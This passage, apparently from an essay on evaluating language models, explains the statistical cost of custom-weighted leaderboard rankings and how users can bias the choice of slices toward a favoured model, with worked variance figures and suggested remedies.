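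Even a perfect log measures how often people ask for something, not how much it matters. A hospital chatbot might get one question about an overdose for every 10,000 about appointments. Its managers would still have to judge how good the answer to the overdose question must be.

### The statistical price of reweighting

Custom weights often make a score less precise. If the slices do not overlap and the results are independent, the variance of the reweighted score is

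variance = w1²·σ1²/n1 + w2²·σ2²/n2 + ... + wK²·σK²/nK,

where, for each slice, w is the weight, σ² is the variance of a single result, and n is the number of results. For votes between evenly matched models, σ² is 0.25.

Suppose a model has 50 votes in one slice and 5,000 in another, and a user gives the first slice 60% of the weight and the second 40%. The variance is

0.6² × 0.25/50 + 0.4² × 0.25/5,000 = 0.0018 + 0.000008 ≈ 0.0018.

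The standard error is therefore about 4.3 points, and the 95% margin is about 8 points either way. Pooling all 5,050 votes gives a margin of only 1.4 points, but the pooled score gives the first slice just 1% of the weight, so it answers a different question. The margin grows quickly as more weight goes to the small slice:

| Weight on the slice with 50 votes | 95% margin (points either way) |
|---|---|
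| 1% (all votes pooled) | 1.4 |
| 20% | 3.0 |
| 40% | 5.6 |
| 60% | 8.3 |
| 100% | 13.9 |

With 60% of the weight, the small slice accounts for nearly all of the variance, so more votes in the large slice would barely reduce the margin of error. Another 200 votes in the small slice would cut it from 8.3 points to 3.8. If the evaluator had collected 60% of the same 5,050 votes in the small slice and 40% in the large one, the margin would be 1.4 points again. An evaluator who knows the weights in advance can avoid the loss of precision by collecting votes in proportion to them.

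Jung and colleagues' most detailed subtopics have especially few votes, averaging about 9 decided votes per model. A user who selects three of them and weights them equally gets a margin of error of about 19 points, which is too wide to separate most models. Popular models have more votes, and smoothing can narrow the margin but may hide an exceptional result.

Fixed weights can have the same problem. In Artificial Analysis' index, a science test with 40 questions and a general test with 1,000 questions each carry 10% of the weight. If a model gets about half the questions right, the choice of questions alone can shift the index by up to about 1.5 points for the science test and 0.3 for the general test. If a reader raised the science test's weight to 50%, that shift would grow from 1.5 points to nearly 8.

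### Narrow aims and favoured models

Jung and colleagues acknowledge that users may set up an evaluation around narrow aims, an incomplete understanding or their organisation's biases. Leaving out a topic is particularly risky because the user never sees how the models perform on it. A tutoring company might reasonably exclude health and relationships, but some of its teenage users will ask about them anyway. Checking the selected topics against a log would reveal the omission, and a minimum standard for sensitive topics, like Zeno's tests, would keep them in the evaluation without giving them much weight.

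Users can also adjust the selection until the model they favour wins. Noise alone makes this easy. If ten models are equally good and a user looks at 20 separate slices, any given model has an 88% chance of coming first in at least one of them. One remedy is to split the votes at random, explore with one half, and calculate the final ranking from the other. This increases the margins of error by about 40%, so the 8-point margin in the earlier example would become 12.

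Splitting the votes does not help when the favoured model is better at something. Suppose a manager wants to buy a model that leads on coding, and decides after seeing the scores that coding matters most. New votes will confirm the lead, but they can't show whether coding deserves the weight. The weights have to come from a source that the results cannot influence, such as a usage log, a colleague with no stake in the choice, or a list of priorities the team wrote down beforehand. One participant in Jung and colleagues' study described first listing the capabilities the team needs, then setting priorities, and then presenting the ranking.

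The interface makes it easy to choose slices and weights after seeing the results, because the ranking changes as soon as the user moves a weight. A simple fix would be to hide the models' names and scores until the user has settled on both. Users would lose little, since they can read sample prompts and remove irrelevant subtopics without seeing any results.

Anyone who publishes a custom ranking should give readers enough information to check it. Ma and colleagues recommend reporting the dataset, the weights and the date with every score. It would also help to state how much the weights can change before a different model wins. A reader who is told that a model wins whenever coding makes up more than 55% of the work can dispute that figure without questioning the whole ranking.
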